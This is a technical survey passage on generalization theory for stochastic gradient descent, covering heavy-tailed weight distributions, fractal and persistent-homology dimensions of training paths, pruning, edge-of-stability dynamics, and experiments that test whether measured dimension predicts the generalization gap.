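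$$w_k=M_kw_{k-1}+q_k,\qquad M_k=I-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}a_ia_i^\top,$$

where $a_i$ is the input of example $i$, $\eta$ is the step size, $B$ is the batch size and $q_k$ depends on the inputs and labels. The noise is partly multiplicative, because the random matrix $M_k$ multiplies the current weights.

For a single weight trained on batches of one example, with $\eta=0.5$ and standard Gaussian inputs $a$, the multiplier is $1-0.5a^2$. An input of 1 halves the weight, while an input of 3 multiplies it by $-3.5$. The multiplier's absolute value exceeds 1 when $|a|>2$, which happens about 4.6% of the time. The weight shrinks on average, but several large inputs in a row can make it very large. The probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length, while the weight grows exponentially with it, so the distribution of the weight has a power-law tail.

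The same reasoning determines the tail index. Suppose that in the long run $\Pr[|w|>t]\approx ct^{-\alpha}$ for large $t$. After one more step, the probability is about

$$\mathbb E\big[c\,(t/|M|)^{-\alpha}\big]=\mathbb E\big[|M|^\alpha\big]\,ct^{-\alpha},$$

since $q_k$ is negligible when the weight is very large. A long-run distribution does not change from step to step, so $\mathbb E[|M|^\alpha]=1$.

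With $d$ weights and Gaussian inputs of variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues show that the variance of the weights becomes infinite at the step size

$$\eta_{\text{crit}}=\frac{2B}{\sigma^2(d+B+1)}.$$

For $d=100$ and $\sigma=1$, $\eta_{\text{crit}}$ is about 0.02 for batches of one example and 0.18 for batches of ten. Larger steps, smaller batches, more weights and larger inputs make the tails heavier. Below $\eta_{\text{crit}}$ the weights still follow a power law, but the tail index is above 2, so the variance is finite. The theorem assumes that SGD uses each example only once.

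*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2020) extends the result to other losses and to algorithms such as Adam and SGD with momentum. The extension requires that updates bring distant weight vectors closer together on average, but that with some probability an update pushes all of them further apart. In linear regression, a batch with fewer examples than weights leaves some directions unchanged, so no update can expand every direction. The second condition thus excludes the small batches that are usual in deep learning, although Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues' theorem covers them in the linear case.

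Bounded inputs, such as images, can also prevent heavy tails. In the example with one weight, if $\eta a^2\le2$ for every possible input, the multiplier's absolute value never exceeds 1, and no sequence of inputs can make the weight grow without limit. Hodgkinson and Mahoney find that linear regression always produces heavy tails if every input value is possible, but can have light tails if some values are impossible and the steps are small enough.

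These theorems are not evidence that gradient noise is heavy-tailed at fixed weights, as *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) points out. They are also hard to reconcile with the continuous-time model behind the dimension bound. That model requires small steps to approximate SGD, but with a fixed batch size, small steps put SGD below $\eta_{\text{crit}}$, where the weights have finite variance.

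Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues checked their theory by running linear regression from 1,600 starting points, which shows how the weights vary from run to run. The estimated tail index fell as $\eta/B$ rose. With RMSProp, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, most estimates were around 2. Training a neural network thousands of times would have taken too much computation, so for networks they treated the weights in each layer as independent draws from one stable distribution. As with gradient noise, this does not separate differences between weights from the randomness of a single weight.

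### Whether heavier tails improve generalization

Several other analyses conflict with the dimension bound's suggestion that heavier tails always help. Hodgkinson and colleagues use a lower tail exponent $a$, which describes very small moves instead of very large ones. They assume that when SGD takes one step from a local minimum, the probability of landing within distance $r$ of that minimum is proportional to $r^a$ for small $r$. They then bound the expected largest generalization gap near the minimum by roughly $C\sqrt{a/m}$ plus a term for the mutual information between the data and the path.

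The exponent $a$ measures how many directions the noise spans. Gaussian noise in all $d$ directions gives $a=d$, because the volume of a ball of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^d$. Noise confined to ten directions gives $a=10$. Stable noise in $d$ directions also gives $a=d$ for every tail index, because its density near zero is positive and finite. Heavy upper tails alone therefore do not reduce the exponent in this bound.

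Other analyses use stability, or how much the trained weights change when one training example changes. In *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Raj and Barsbey (2022) study least-squares regression with added noise from a stable distribution. They find that heavier tails reduce the generalization error only up to a threshold that depends on the variance of the data. They also prove matching lower bounds on stability, so the relation isn't just an artifact of loose bounds. In *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed SGD with General Loss Functions*, Raj (2023) extends the approach to a class of losses that includes non-convex ones.

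Dang, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, study the effect of momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next. For quadratic losses with stable noise of index between 1 and 2, their generalization bound is always larger with momentum than without it. They conclude that momentum and heavy tails can be harmful together. Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that the actual generalization gap is larger with momentum. For general losses, they found the two cases hard to compare.

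All three stability papers assume that the noise follows a stable distribution and is independent of the weights. Measurements of gradient noise do not support this, so the results apply most directly to algorithms that add such noise deliberately.

Large jumps may also help by moving SGD out of narrow minima of the loss, which many researchers associate with poor generalization. With small Gaussian noise, the time SGD takes to leave a minimum grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it. With stable noise, SGD can jump over the barrier, so the time depends on the barrier's distance instead of its height. This idea originally motivated the 2019 measurements.

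Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, strengthen the effect by adding heavy-tailed noise and then limiting the length of each step. If leaving a minimum takes at least $J$ steps of the maximum length, SGD with step size $\eta$ stays there for roughly $\eta^{-(J(\alpha-1)+1)}$ steps. For $\alpha=1.5$ and $\eta=0.01$, that is 1,000 steps when $J=1$ and 10,000 when $J=2$. When $\eta$ is small, SGD therefore spends nearly all its time in the widest minima. In their deep learning experiments, this method found flatter minima and generalized better than ordinary SGD. The benefit comes from large jumps, which don't affect the path's dimension.

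### Heavy-tailed weights are easier to prune

Heavy tails also connect the study of training paths with compression. In *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues (2021) use the fact that a few large values dominate a long list of independent heavy-tailed numbers. In a long list of Gaussian weights, the largest 10% carry about 44% of the sum of squares, and this share stays about the same as the list grows. For heavy-tailed weights with a tail index below 2, the share tends to 100% as the list grows. One can then set the other 90% to zero with little relative change in the weight vector.

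How quickly this happens depends strongly on $\alpha$. For $d$ weights, the sum of all squares grows like $d^{2/\alpha}$, while the sum for the smallest 90% grows only like $d$, so their share of the total shrinks like $d^{1-2/\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1.5$, a thousand times as many weights cuts this share to a tenth. Barsbey and colleagues estimated $\alpha\approx1.95$ for one convolutional layer that they present as representative. At that value, halving the share takes about 500 billion times as many weights, so the limit theorem explains little about such a layer.

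Barsbey and colleagues assume that, as the network and the training time grow, the weights become independent and those within each layer share one heavy-tailed distribution. Weak dependence can replace independence, but they do not prove that SGD produces weights that meet these conditions. Under these assumptions, they show that the relative error from removing any fixed fraction of the weights goes to zero. They prove similar results for removing small singular values or whole units.

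They then follow Arora and colleagues' approach to bound the pruned network's error rate. If a fraction $\kappa$ of the $d$ weights remains, their bound contains a term of at least $\sqrt{\kappa d\ln m/m}$. Pruning therefore replaces the total number of weights in this term with the number remaining. For their MNIST network, with 14 million weights and 60,000 training images, the term is below 1 only if fewer than about 5,500 weights remain, or 0.04% of the total.

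Barsbey and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with many step sizes and two batch sizes, until the networks classified every training example correctly. A larger $\eta/B$ gave lower estimates of the tail index. When they removed the same share of each network's smallest weights, networks with lower estimates kept much more of their test accuracy. The networks with the highest estimates consistently had the worst test accuracy even before pruning. Removing whole units from fully connected networks worked less well.

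Pooling the weights of a layer is appropriate here, since pruning depends on how the weights differ in size. But the experiments do not show that heavy tails cause better generalization, because Barsbey and colleagues changed the tails by changing $\eta/B$, which may affect test accuracy in other ways.

### Injected noise and large learning rates

Wan, Barsbey and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks Trained with Heavy-Tailed SGD*, avoid the unproved assumption by adding stable noise to the weights at every step. They study a network that averages the outputs of its single hidden layer's units, and train only the units' incoming weights. As the number of units grows, the units' weight vectors become independent and heavy-tailed. For any fraction of units pruned, the relative pruning error is then small with high probability if the network is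 wide enough and the step size is small enough. The proof uses gradients computed on all the data, so the injected noise is the only noise.

The guarantee covers the weight vectors but not the network's outputs. Removing 90% of the units deletes their contributions to the average, which can change the output by an amount that does not shrink as the network grows. The relative error in the weights still goes to zero because the few largest weight vectors become so large. The experiments are therefore important evidence about how pruning affects performance. Networks trained with the injected noise, including convolutional networks and networks with several hidden layers, kept their test performance better under pruning, though their training and test errors before pruning were slightly higher.

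In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) returned to the effect of large steps, training networks on data with misleading cues. In one data set, each image showed two handwritten digits. The dimmer digit always determined the label, while the brighter one matched the label in 97.5% of training images but was uninformative in the test set. They measured compressibility by removing between 10% and 90% of the units or filters and comparing test accuracy before and after.

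Across many data sets and architectures, larger learning rates (step sizes) made networks easier to prune and less dependent on the misleading cues. With large steps, networks make confident mistakes on training examples in which the cue points to the wrong label, and Barsbey and colleagues find that these mistakes play an important part in the effect. They also present evidence that the same process helps on ordinary image data, which often contain hidden cues of this kind. This explanation of why large steps improve generalization does not require heavy tails.

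## Other definitions of the dimension of a training run

Şimşekli and colleagues' bound requires a continuous-time model of SGD, condition H4 on the shape of the path, and a loss that is Lipschitz in the weights. Later papers drop these requirements one or two at a time. Most also use the dimension of a different object, which may be the long-run distribution of the weights, the losses along the path, or the set of places where training can end up.

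### SGD as a random choice of maps

*Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Camuto, Deligiannidis and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the discrete steps of SGD directly. For a fixed training set, each batch $i$ defines a map $h_i$ from the current weights to the next ones, and SGD picks one of these maps at random at every step. Such a collection of maps is called an iterated function system, and its long-run behavior is often fractal.

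Their smallest example has one weight and two training examples, with losses $w^2/2$ and $w^2/2-w$. With batches of one example, each training step applies either $w\mapsto(1-\eta)w$ or $w\mapsto(1-\eta)w+\eta$. At $\eta=2/3$, the first map shrinks the interval from 0 to 1 onto its left third, and the second shrinks it onto its right third. Applying the maps repeatedly brings the weight toward the Cantor set, which has dimension $\ln2/\ln3\approx0.63$. At $\eta=0.9$ the dimension is $\ln2/\ln10\approx0.30$. At $\eta\le1/2$ the two images together cover the whole interval, so the limiting set has no gaps.

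The same count works in general. With $N$ equally likely batches, $k$ steps can lead to $N^k$ different images of the starting region. If each step shrinks distances by a factor of $e^{-c}$ on average, these images are about $e^{-ck}$ across, so the dimension is at most about $\ln N/c$. Camuto and colleagues use a bound of this form with

$$c=-\mathbb E\big[\ln\|I-\eta H_i(w)\|_2\big],$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of the loss on batch $i$, and the average runs over batches and long-run weights.

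The dimension $D$ in their theorem belongs to the long-run distribution of the weights. It is the smallest Hausdorff dimension of any set that contains the weights with probability 1. For one draw $w$ from this distribution and large enough $m$, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$|R(w)-\hat R(w)|\le8\nu\sqrt{\frac{D\ln^2(mL^2)+\ln(13M/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Here $\nu$ measures the spread of the losses, and $M$ again measures dependence on the data. The theorem needs no continuous-time model and no heavy tails, and it weakens H4. The probability of a small ball around a typical $w$ must still behave like some power of the ball's radius, but the constants need not be the same everywhere. However, the maps must contract on average, meaning that the average of $\ln L_i$ must be negative, where $L_i$ is the largest factor by which $h_i$ can stretch the distance between two points. The theorem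 covers a single network drawn after infinitely long training, whereas the earlier one covered the worst network on the path.

For least squares with weight decay $\lambda$ and a small enough step size, the dimension is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\ln\big(1/(1-\eta\lambda)\big)}.$$

With 50,000 examples in 500 batches, $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the formula gives about 6,200. For $L=1$, the square root in the theorem is already 3.8 before it is multiplied by $8\nu$. Without weight decay, the formula gives infinity because small batches leave some directions unchanged. For a network with one hidden layer, a similar formula holds only if $\lambda$ exceeds a constant that grows with the inputs and the prediction errors.

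Larger batches also lower the dimension. If one batch contains all the data, $N=1$ and the dimension is 0, since training converges to a single point. But Camuto and colleagues note that $M$ can then become arbitrarily large, so a dimension of 0 does not by itself guarantee good generalization.

To estimate $c$ for real networks, they average $\ln\|I-\eta H_i(w)\|_2$ over random batches and late iterates. They do this for networks with about 20 million weights without writing out the matrix. However, this norm is at least 1 whenever the Hessian has a zero or negative eigenvalue, so a network with flat directions or negative curvature in most batches has $c\le0$, and the formula gives no bound.

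### Dimension from minimum spanning trees

In *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021) return to the path itself and look for a better way to measure its dimension. They use persistent homology, which describes the shape of a set of points at every scale. In its simplest form, this method grows a ball around each point and records the distances at which separate clusters merge.

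These distances are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. For a finite set $W$ with minimum spanning tree $T$, the $\alpha$-weighted lifetime sum is

$$E_\alpha(W)=\sum_{e\in T}|e|^\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a free exponent, unrelated to the tail index. The persistent-homology dimension of a set is the smallest $\alpha$ for which $E_\alpha$ has a fixed upper bound across all its finite subsets. For any bounded set, this dimension equals the upper Minkowski dimension.

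This equality lets Birdal and colleagues drop H4 and the model of SGD as a random process. They still assume a Lipschitz loss and keep the constant $M$. Their bound is the corrected Theorem 2 with the new dimension in place of the Hausdorff dimension.

To see how to estimate the dimension, spread $k$ points evenly over a set of dimension $D$. Neighbors are then about $k^{-1/D}$ apart, and the tree has $k-1$ edges, so

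$$E_\alpha\approx k\cdot k^{-\alpha/D}=k^{1-\alpha/D}.$$

On a plot of $\ln E_\alpha$ against $\ln k$, the slope is $a=1-\alpha/D$, so $D=\alpha/(1-a)$. Birdal and colleagues set $\alpha=1$, which makes $E_1$ the total length of the tree. If going from 250 to 1,000 points doubles this length, the slope is 0.5 and the estimate is 2. If the points lie on a line segment, the length stops growing and the estimate is 1. The length also stops growing for the Cantor set, so the estimate would again be 1, although the set's dimension is 0.63. Birdal and colleagues assume that training paths have a dimension above 1.

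They take the last 200 iterates of training (1,000 for AlexNet), draw random subsets of increasing size, compute $E_1$ for each and fit a line. On simulated stable processes in 128 dimensions, where the tail index is the true dimension, the estimates were slightly too high. The estimate is also differentiable, so they could compute it from a sliding window of recent iterates and add it to the training loss as a penalty. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the penalty raised test accuracy, mostly at learning rates where ordinary training converged poorly.

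The method has two weaknesses as a guarantee. First, it gives a lower bound on $D$, while a generalization bound needs an upper one. Birdal and colleagues prove that $E_\alpha$ grows no faster than about $k^{1-\alpha/D}$ and present this as a way to estimate an upper bound on $D$, but the inequality limits the slope $a$ from above, so for large $k$ it shows that $D$ is at least $\alpha/(1-a)$. Second, a few hundred points give little information about a space with millions of dimensions. Independent Gaussian points in such a space are all nearly the same distance apart, so $E_\alpha$ grows in proportion to $k$, the slope is about 1, and the formula divides by nearly zero. A finite estimate must therefore reflect how successive iterates depend on one another.

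### Distance measured by the losses

Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, object to the Lipschitz assumption. For fully connected networks, the constant $L$ can grow exponentially with depth even when the weights stay in a bounded region. They replace the Euclidean distance between two weight vectors with the average difference between their losses on the training set:

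$$\rho_S(w,w')=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m|\ell(w,z_i)-\ell(w',z_i)|,$$

where $z_i$ is the $i$-th training example. Two weight vectors can now be at distance zero without being equal, for example when they differ only by a rescaling of hidden units.

With this distance, moving a weight vector by $r$ changes its empirical risk by at most $r$, so no Lipschitz constant is needed. The loss only has to be continuous and bounded by some $B$. However, the covering argument must also limit the change in expected risk, which $\rho_S$ does not control. Dupuis and colleagues therefore cut the path into about $\sqrt m$ slices, so that the expected risk varies by at most roughly $B/\sqrt m$ within each, and cover every slice separately. For 50,000 examples there are about 224 slices, and the union bound over them adds only 5.4 nats.

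Let $D_S$ be the upper Minkowski dimension of the path under $\rho_S$. Their Theorem 3.5 bounds the largest gap $R-\hat R$ on the path by

$$\frac{B}{\sqrt m-1}+r+\sqrt{\frac{2B^2}{m}\Big((D_S+\varepsilon)\ln\frac2r+\ln\frac{\sqrt m}{\delta}+I\Big)}$$

for any $\varepsilon>0$ and every $r$ below some threshold. The threshold is unknown and can depend on $m$, so the bound is still asymptotic. The information term $I$ is harder to interpret than in earlier bounds, because the covers depend on the data through both the path and the distance.

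A further assumption, geometric stability, gives a simpler information term. Under this assumption, removing one training example moves the centers of the cover by at most order $m^{-\alpha}$, as measured by the losses, for some $\alpha<3/2$. But the bound then shrinks only like $m^{-\alpha/3}$. For $\alpha=1$ and 50,000 examples, $m^{-\alpha/3}$ is 0.027, while $m^{-1/2}$ is 0.0045. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) restores the $m^{-1/2}$ rate by assuming instead that covering numbers approach their limiting growth rate uniformly in $m$.

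The computation follows Birdal and colleagues, with $\rho_S$ as the distance and 5,000 extra iterations of SGD after convergence. Evaluating the loss on every training example at every iterate takes a lot of computation, but using a random 40% of the training data gave almost the same dimension.

The choice of loss matters more. Under the 0–1 loss, each network corresponds to a list of $m$ zeros and ones. There are finitely many such lists, so every path has dimension 0, even one through networks that memorized their labels. Dupuis and colleagues therefore compute the dimension from cross-entropy, the smooth loss used in training, and compare that dimension with the gap in accuracy. Their theorem does not cover that combination, and cross-entropy is not bounded.

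They also acknowledge that the 5,000 iterates form a finite set, whose dimension is 0. They treat the iterates as an approximation to a full path, reasoning that the persistent-homology dimension of an infinite set is also determined by its finite subsets.

### Lengths and effective numbers of points

Andreeva and colleagues avoid the need for such an approximation. They drop the dimension and put the lifetime sum itself into the bound. Let $W$ be the finite list of iterates from some step onward, and let $\rho$ be either the Euclidean or the loss-based distance. In the form that Leroux and colleagues give, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest gap on the list is at most

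$$2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1+K_\alpha E_\alpha(W))}{m}}+\frac{2B}{\sqrt m}+3B\sqrt{\frac{I+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},\qquad K_\alpha=2\Big(\frac{2L\sqrt m}{B}\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

The logarithm comes from counting the balls needed to cover the iterates. Let $P$ be the largest number of iterates that are all more than $r$ apart. Balls of radius $r$ around $P$ such iterates cover the whole list, since any uncovered iterate could be added to them. Their spanning tree has $P-1$ edges longer than $r$, so its lifetime sum is at least $(P-1)r^\alpha$. That sum is at most $2E_\alpha(W)$, because walking around the full tree crosses each edge twice, and skipping the other iterates only shortens the walk. Hence $P\le1+2E_\alpha(W)/r^\alpha$. Setting $r=B/(2L\sqrt m)$ gives the expression inside the logarithm.

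Iterates that are close together contribute short edges and lower the bound, but only slightly. At $\alpha=0$ the sum just counts edges, so for 5,000 distinct iterates, 50,000 examples and $B=1$, the first term is 0.038 however the iterates are arranged. A better description of their shape can therefore improve the bound by at most 0.038. If the bound is much larger than that, most of it comes from the information term, which Andreeva and colleagues acknowledge keeps their bounds from being fully computable. They aim mainly to show a correlation with the generalization error.

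Their second measure, positive magnitude, estimates how many separate points a set appears to contain at a given scale $s$. Assign each point $a$ a weight $\beta(a)$ such that

$$\sum_{b\in W}e^{-s\rho(a,b)}\beta(b)=1\quad\text{for every }a\in W.$$

The sum of the weights is the magnitude. Two points at distance $t$ each get weight $1/(1+e^{-st})$, so the magnitude rises from 1 when they nearly coincide to 2 when they are far apart. In larger sets some weights can be negative, and positive magnitude adds up only the positive ones. In the corresponding bound, the first two terms become

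$$\frac2s\ln\mathrm{PMag}(Ls\,W)+\frac{sB^2}{m},$$

where $\mathrm{PMag}(Ls\,W)$ is the positive magnitude at scale $Ls$. For 5,000 well-separated iterates the best $s$ is about 920, and the two terms add up to 0.037, almost the same as before.

Lifetime sums have since been used to study models other than classifiers. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses $E_1$ with a data-dependent distance to analyze diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise.

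### Training at large learning rates

Unlike these later path measures, Camuto and colleagues' long-run distribution requires training to contract, a requirement that fails at large learning rates. Suppose the weights are displaced slightly from a minimum along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue $\kappa$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta\kappa$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\kappa=25$, the factor is $-1.5$, so the displacement changes sign and grows by half at every step. Displacements grow in this way whenever $\kappa>2/\eta$.

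Cohen and coauthors observed in 2021 that the largest eigenvalue in neural network training often stays near or above $2/\eta$ while the training loss keeps falling. They called this regime the edge of stability. Nearby runs drift apart, yet the weights can remain in a bounded region because displacements shrink in other directions and the loss is not exactly quadratic.

In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) define a dimension for this regime, measured on a random attractor. The attractor depends on an infinite sequence $\omega$ of batches that extends into both the past and the future. Suppose training started from every point of a large bounded region at some distant past time and used the batches in $\omega$. As the starting time recedes into the past, the present weights approach a set $\mathcal A(\omega)$, which is the attractor. One more training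 step maps $\mathcal A(\omega)$ to the attractor for the sequence shifted by one batch. A unique compact attractor exists if every bounded starting region eventually enters, and stays in, some bounded set.

The attractor for a fixed sequence of batches differs from the long-run distribution, which mixes all batch sequences together. In the Cantor example, a fixed sequence brings all starting points to the same place, so the attractor is a single point of dimension 0, although the long-run distribution has dimension 0.63.

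### The sharpness dimension

For a training step from $w$, let $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_d$ be the singular values (stretching factors) of the Jacobian, which for SGD is $I-\eta H(w)$ with the current batch's Hessian. Tuci and colleagues define the expansion rates as

$$\lambda_k=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{w\in\mathcal A(\omega)}\ln\sigma_k(\omega,w)\Big],\qquad \lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d.$$

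A positive rate means expansion and a negative one contraction. Let $j$ be the largest number for which $\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_j\ge0$. The sharpness dimension is

$$\dim_S\mathcal A=j+\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_j}{|\lambda_{j+1}|}.$$

It is 0 if $\lambda_1<0$, and $d$ if all the rates together have a nonnegative sum.

If the rates are $0.3$, $-0.1$ and $-0.5$, the running totals are $0.3$, $0.2$ and $-0.3$, so $j=2$ and the dimension is $2+0.2/0.5=2.4$. A covering argument explains the formula. One step turns a ball of radius $r$ into an ellipsoid with half-axes $e^{0.3}r$, $e^{-0.1}r$ and $e^{-0.5}r$. Covering this ellipsoid with balls of radius $e^{-0.5}r$ takes about $e^{0.8}\cdot e^{0.4}=e^{1.2}$ balls. Each step therefore multiplies the number of balls by $e^{1.2}$ and their radius by $e^{-0.5}$, which gives a dimension of $1.2/0.5=2.4$.

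The proof follows this argument. The main difficulty is that covering an ellipsoid in $d$ dimensions can take up to $3^d$ times as many balls as estimated above. Tuci and colleagues treat a long block of steps as a single step, so the factor $3^d$ appears only once per block and its effect vanishes as the block grows. They conclude that the upper Minkowski dimension of the attractor is at most $\dim_S\mathcal A$.

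Theorem 4.5 combines this result with a covering bound for data-dependent sets. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $B$ and is $L$-Lipschitz. Then there is a constant $C$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta-\gamma$ over the training set and the batches, and for every radius $r$ below a threshold that depends on $m$ and $\gamma$,

$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal A}\big(R(w)-\hat R(w)\big)\le2Lr+2B\sqrt{\frac{4\dim_S\mathcal A\,\ln(1/r)}{m}}+\frac{I_\infty(\mathcal A,S)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\sqrt m}+\frac{CB^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

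The term $I_\infty(\mathcal A,S)$ measures how much the attractor depends on the training data. A second theorem replaces this term with a stability condition, but its dependence on the dimension is much looser. For a dimension of 2.4, $m=50{,}000$ examples, $B=L=1$ and $r=1/\sqrt m$, the dimension term in Theorem 4.5 is 0.064. The second theorem bounds the expected largest gap by about 0.45, even if its stability constant is as small as $1/m$.

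### What the theorem demands

Theorem 4.5 brings back the Lipschitz assumption and adds several conditions on the dynamics:

- The update must have two continuous derivatives, which for SGD means three for the loss. ReLU networks do not satisfy this.
- No training step may flatten a direction completely anywhere on the attractor, so $1/\eta$ cannot be an eigenvalue of a batch Hessian there.
- The largest first and second derivatives of the update on the attractor must have logarithms with finite averages.
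- The running total of the rates must start at or above zero and eventually become negative. This excludes training that contracts in every direction.
- Over many steps, volumes of each dimension must grow at the same exponential rate from every point of the attractor.

The last condition, bounded distortion, is especially restrictive. For example, full-batch gradient descent violates it on a loss with a saddle point and a stable minimum. A run that starts exactly at either point stays there, so both belong to the attractor, but small displacements grow exponentially only at the saddle point. Random batches may remove such fixed points, but nobody has shown that SGD on a neural network satisfies bounded distortion.

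Even when the conditions hold, they guarantee only that the dimension is below the number of weights. With 50,000 examples and the values above, the dimension term exceeds 1 once the dimension passes about 580. Flat directions make such a large dimension likely, because each direction with a rate of zero adds 1 to the dimension. If one rate is 0.3, the next 100,000 are zero and the rest are $-0.5$, the dimension is 100,001.6. Tuci and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and found that a large fraction of its Hessian eigenvalues were near zero. Negative eigenvalues also add to the dimension, because they produce expansion at any learning rate.

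Computing the sharpness dimension requires the whole spectrum of the Hessian, but not a record of the path. For a network with 12,960 weights, Tuci and colleagues computed the singular values exactly for random batches and averaged their logarithms. For larger networks they used stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which estimates the distribution of eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying random vectors by the Hessian. They then converted each eigenvalue $\kappa$ to $\ln|1-\eta\kappa|$.

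These calculations use the Hessian at a single weight vector near the end of training, while the definition takes the largest value over the whole attractor. If that weight vector lies on the attractor, the exact calculation can underestimate the expansion rates but not overestimate them. The mismatch is greater for AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's steps, because $I-\eta H$ is not the Jacobian of its update.

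## Whether measured dimension predicts generalization

The bounds for training paths contain information terms and thresholds that are hard or impossible to compute, so the practical case for using dimension depends on experiments. These experiments test whether networks with a higher measured dimension also have a larger generalization gap.

### The usual test

A typical experiment trains one architecture many times with different settings. Tan and colleagues, following a design by Dupuis and colleagues, train 36 networks, one for each combination of six learning rates and six batch sizes. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learning rates run from 0.005 to 0.1 and the batch sizes from 32 to 256. They train each network until it classifies every training example correctly, then run SGD for another 5,000 iterations and estimate the dimension from those iterates.

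Two rank correlations compare the dimension with the gap. Spearman's $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks instead of values. Kendall's $\tau$ looks at every pair of networks and counts the pair as concordant if the network with the higher dimension also has the larger gap:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{concordant pairs}-\text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The 36 networks form 630 pairs, and $\tau=0.61$ means that about 507 of them are concordant. Both coefficients ignore the size of the generalization gap, so a bound that is a hundred times too large can still have a perfect rank correlation with it.

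### Early results

In 2020 Şimşekli and colleagues trained VGG networks with 4 to 19 layers, and 1.3 to 20 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They varied the step size and batch size, trained for 100 epochs and estimated $\beta$, the largest tail index of any layer, from the last epoch. Networks with a larger $\beta$ had larger generalization gaps. The four-layer network had the fewest weights but a much higher $\beta$ and gap than the others, so $\beta$ tracked the gap better than the weight count did. $\beta$ also tracked the gap better than the ratio of step size to batch size, which tracked it only in the networks with 16 and 19 layers.

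Some of the estimates were above 2, the largest possible tail index. Şimşekli and colleagues call this an artifact of the estimator. They may be right, but then $\beta=2$ for every network with such an estimate, and the theory cannot be used to rank these networks. Any correlation with generalization among them comes from differences between estimates that have no meaning in the theory.

Later measures did not use the tail index. Birdal and colleagues reported that their spanning-tree dimension correlates with the generalization gap. Dupuis and colleagues found that both this dimension, which uses Euclidean distance, and their own loss-based version correlate positively with the gap, and that the loss-based version did slightly better. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* reports that Andreeva and colleagues then improved on these results with lifetime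 sums and positive magnitude.

### A shared cause

Tan and colleagues repeated the grid experiment and added two simple comparisons, the length of the final weight vector and the ratio of learning rate to batch size. They used California housing prices, where the network predicts a number and the gap is a difference in loss, as well as MNIST and CIFAR-10. These are the Spearman correlations with the gap:

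| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Weight norm | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 layers, housing | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, housing | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

The AlexNet figures come from one random seed, and the others are averages over ten. Except for the −0.31, the dimensions correlate positively, as the theory predicts. But on the image data the ratio, which is known before training, ranks the networks better than either dimension does. The weight norm has the strongest correlation on housing and nearly the strongest elsewhere, but the sign of its correlation changes between the two kinds of task.

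The ratio could produce the other correlations by itself. Suppose it affects the dimension and the gap separately and linearly, with independent noise. The correlation between dimension and gap is then the product of their correlations with the ratio. For the seven-layer MNIST network, the ratio's correlation with the gap is −0.98. A correlation of −0.80 between the ratio and the Euclidean dimension would give a product of 0.78, the value in the table, even if the dimension had no effect on the gap.

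The learning rate could plausibly affect the measured dimension, because the dimension is computed from the SGD iterates themselves. Longer steps alone cannot change it, since doubling all distances doubles the length of every spanning tree and leaves the slope on the logarithmic plot unchanged. To have an effect, the learning rate must also change how the iterates are arranged relative to one another.

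The −0.31 for AlexNet comes from several networks trained at high learning rates, which had very high loss-based dimensions but small generalization gaps. All of them had reached 100% training accuracy. Tan and colleagues could not explain why Dupuis and colleagues had seen no such networks.

### Correcting for the training settings

One common correction is the granulated Kendall coefficient, which Yiding Jiang and coauthors introduced in a large comparison of generalization measures. It compares only networks that differ in a single setting. In a $6\times6$ grid, that means computing $\tau$ separately for each row and column and averaging the 12 results. Batch size then cannot confound a comparison between learning rates, but the learning rate itself still varies and can influence both quantities. For the seven-layer MNIST network, the granulated coefficients are 0.88 and 0.90 for the two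 dimensions and −0.91 for the ratio.

Tan and colleagues also compute partial correlations. They fix the batch size, regress both the dimension and the generalization gap on the learning rate, and correlate the residuals. If the learning rate explains the whole relation between dimension and gap, the correlation should be near zero.

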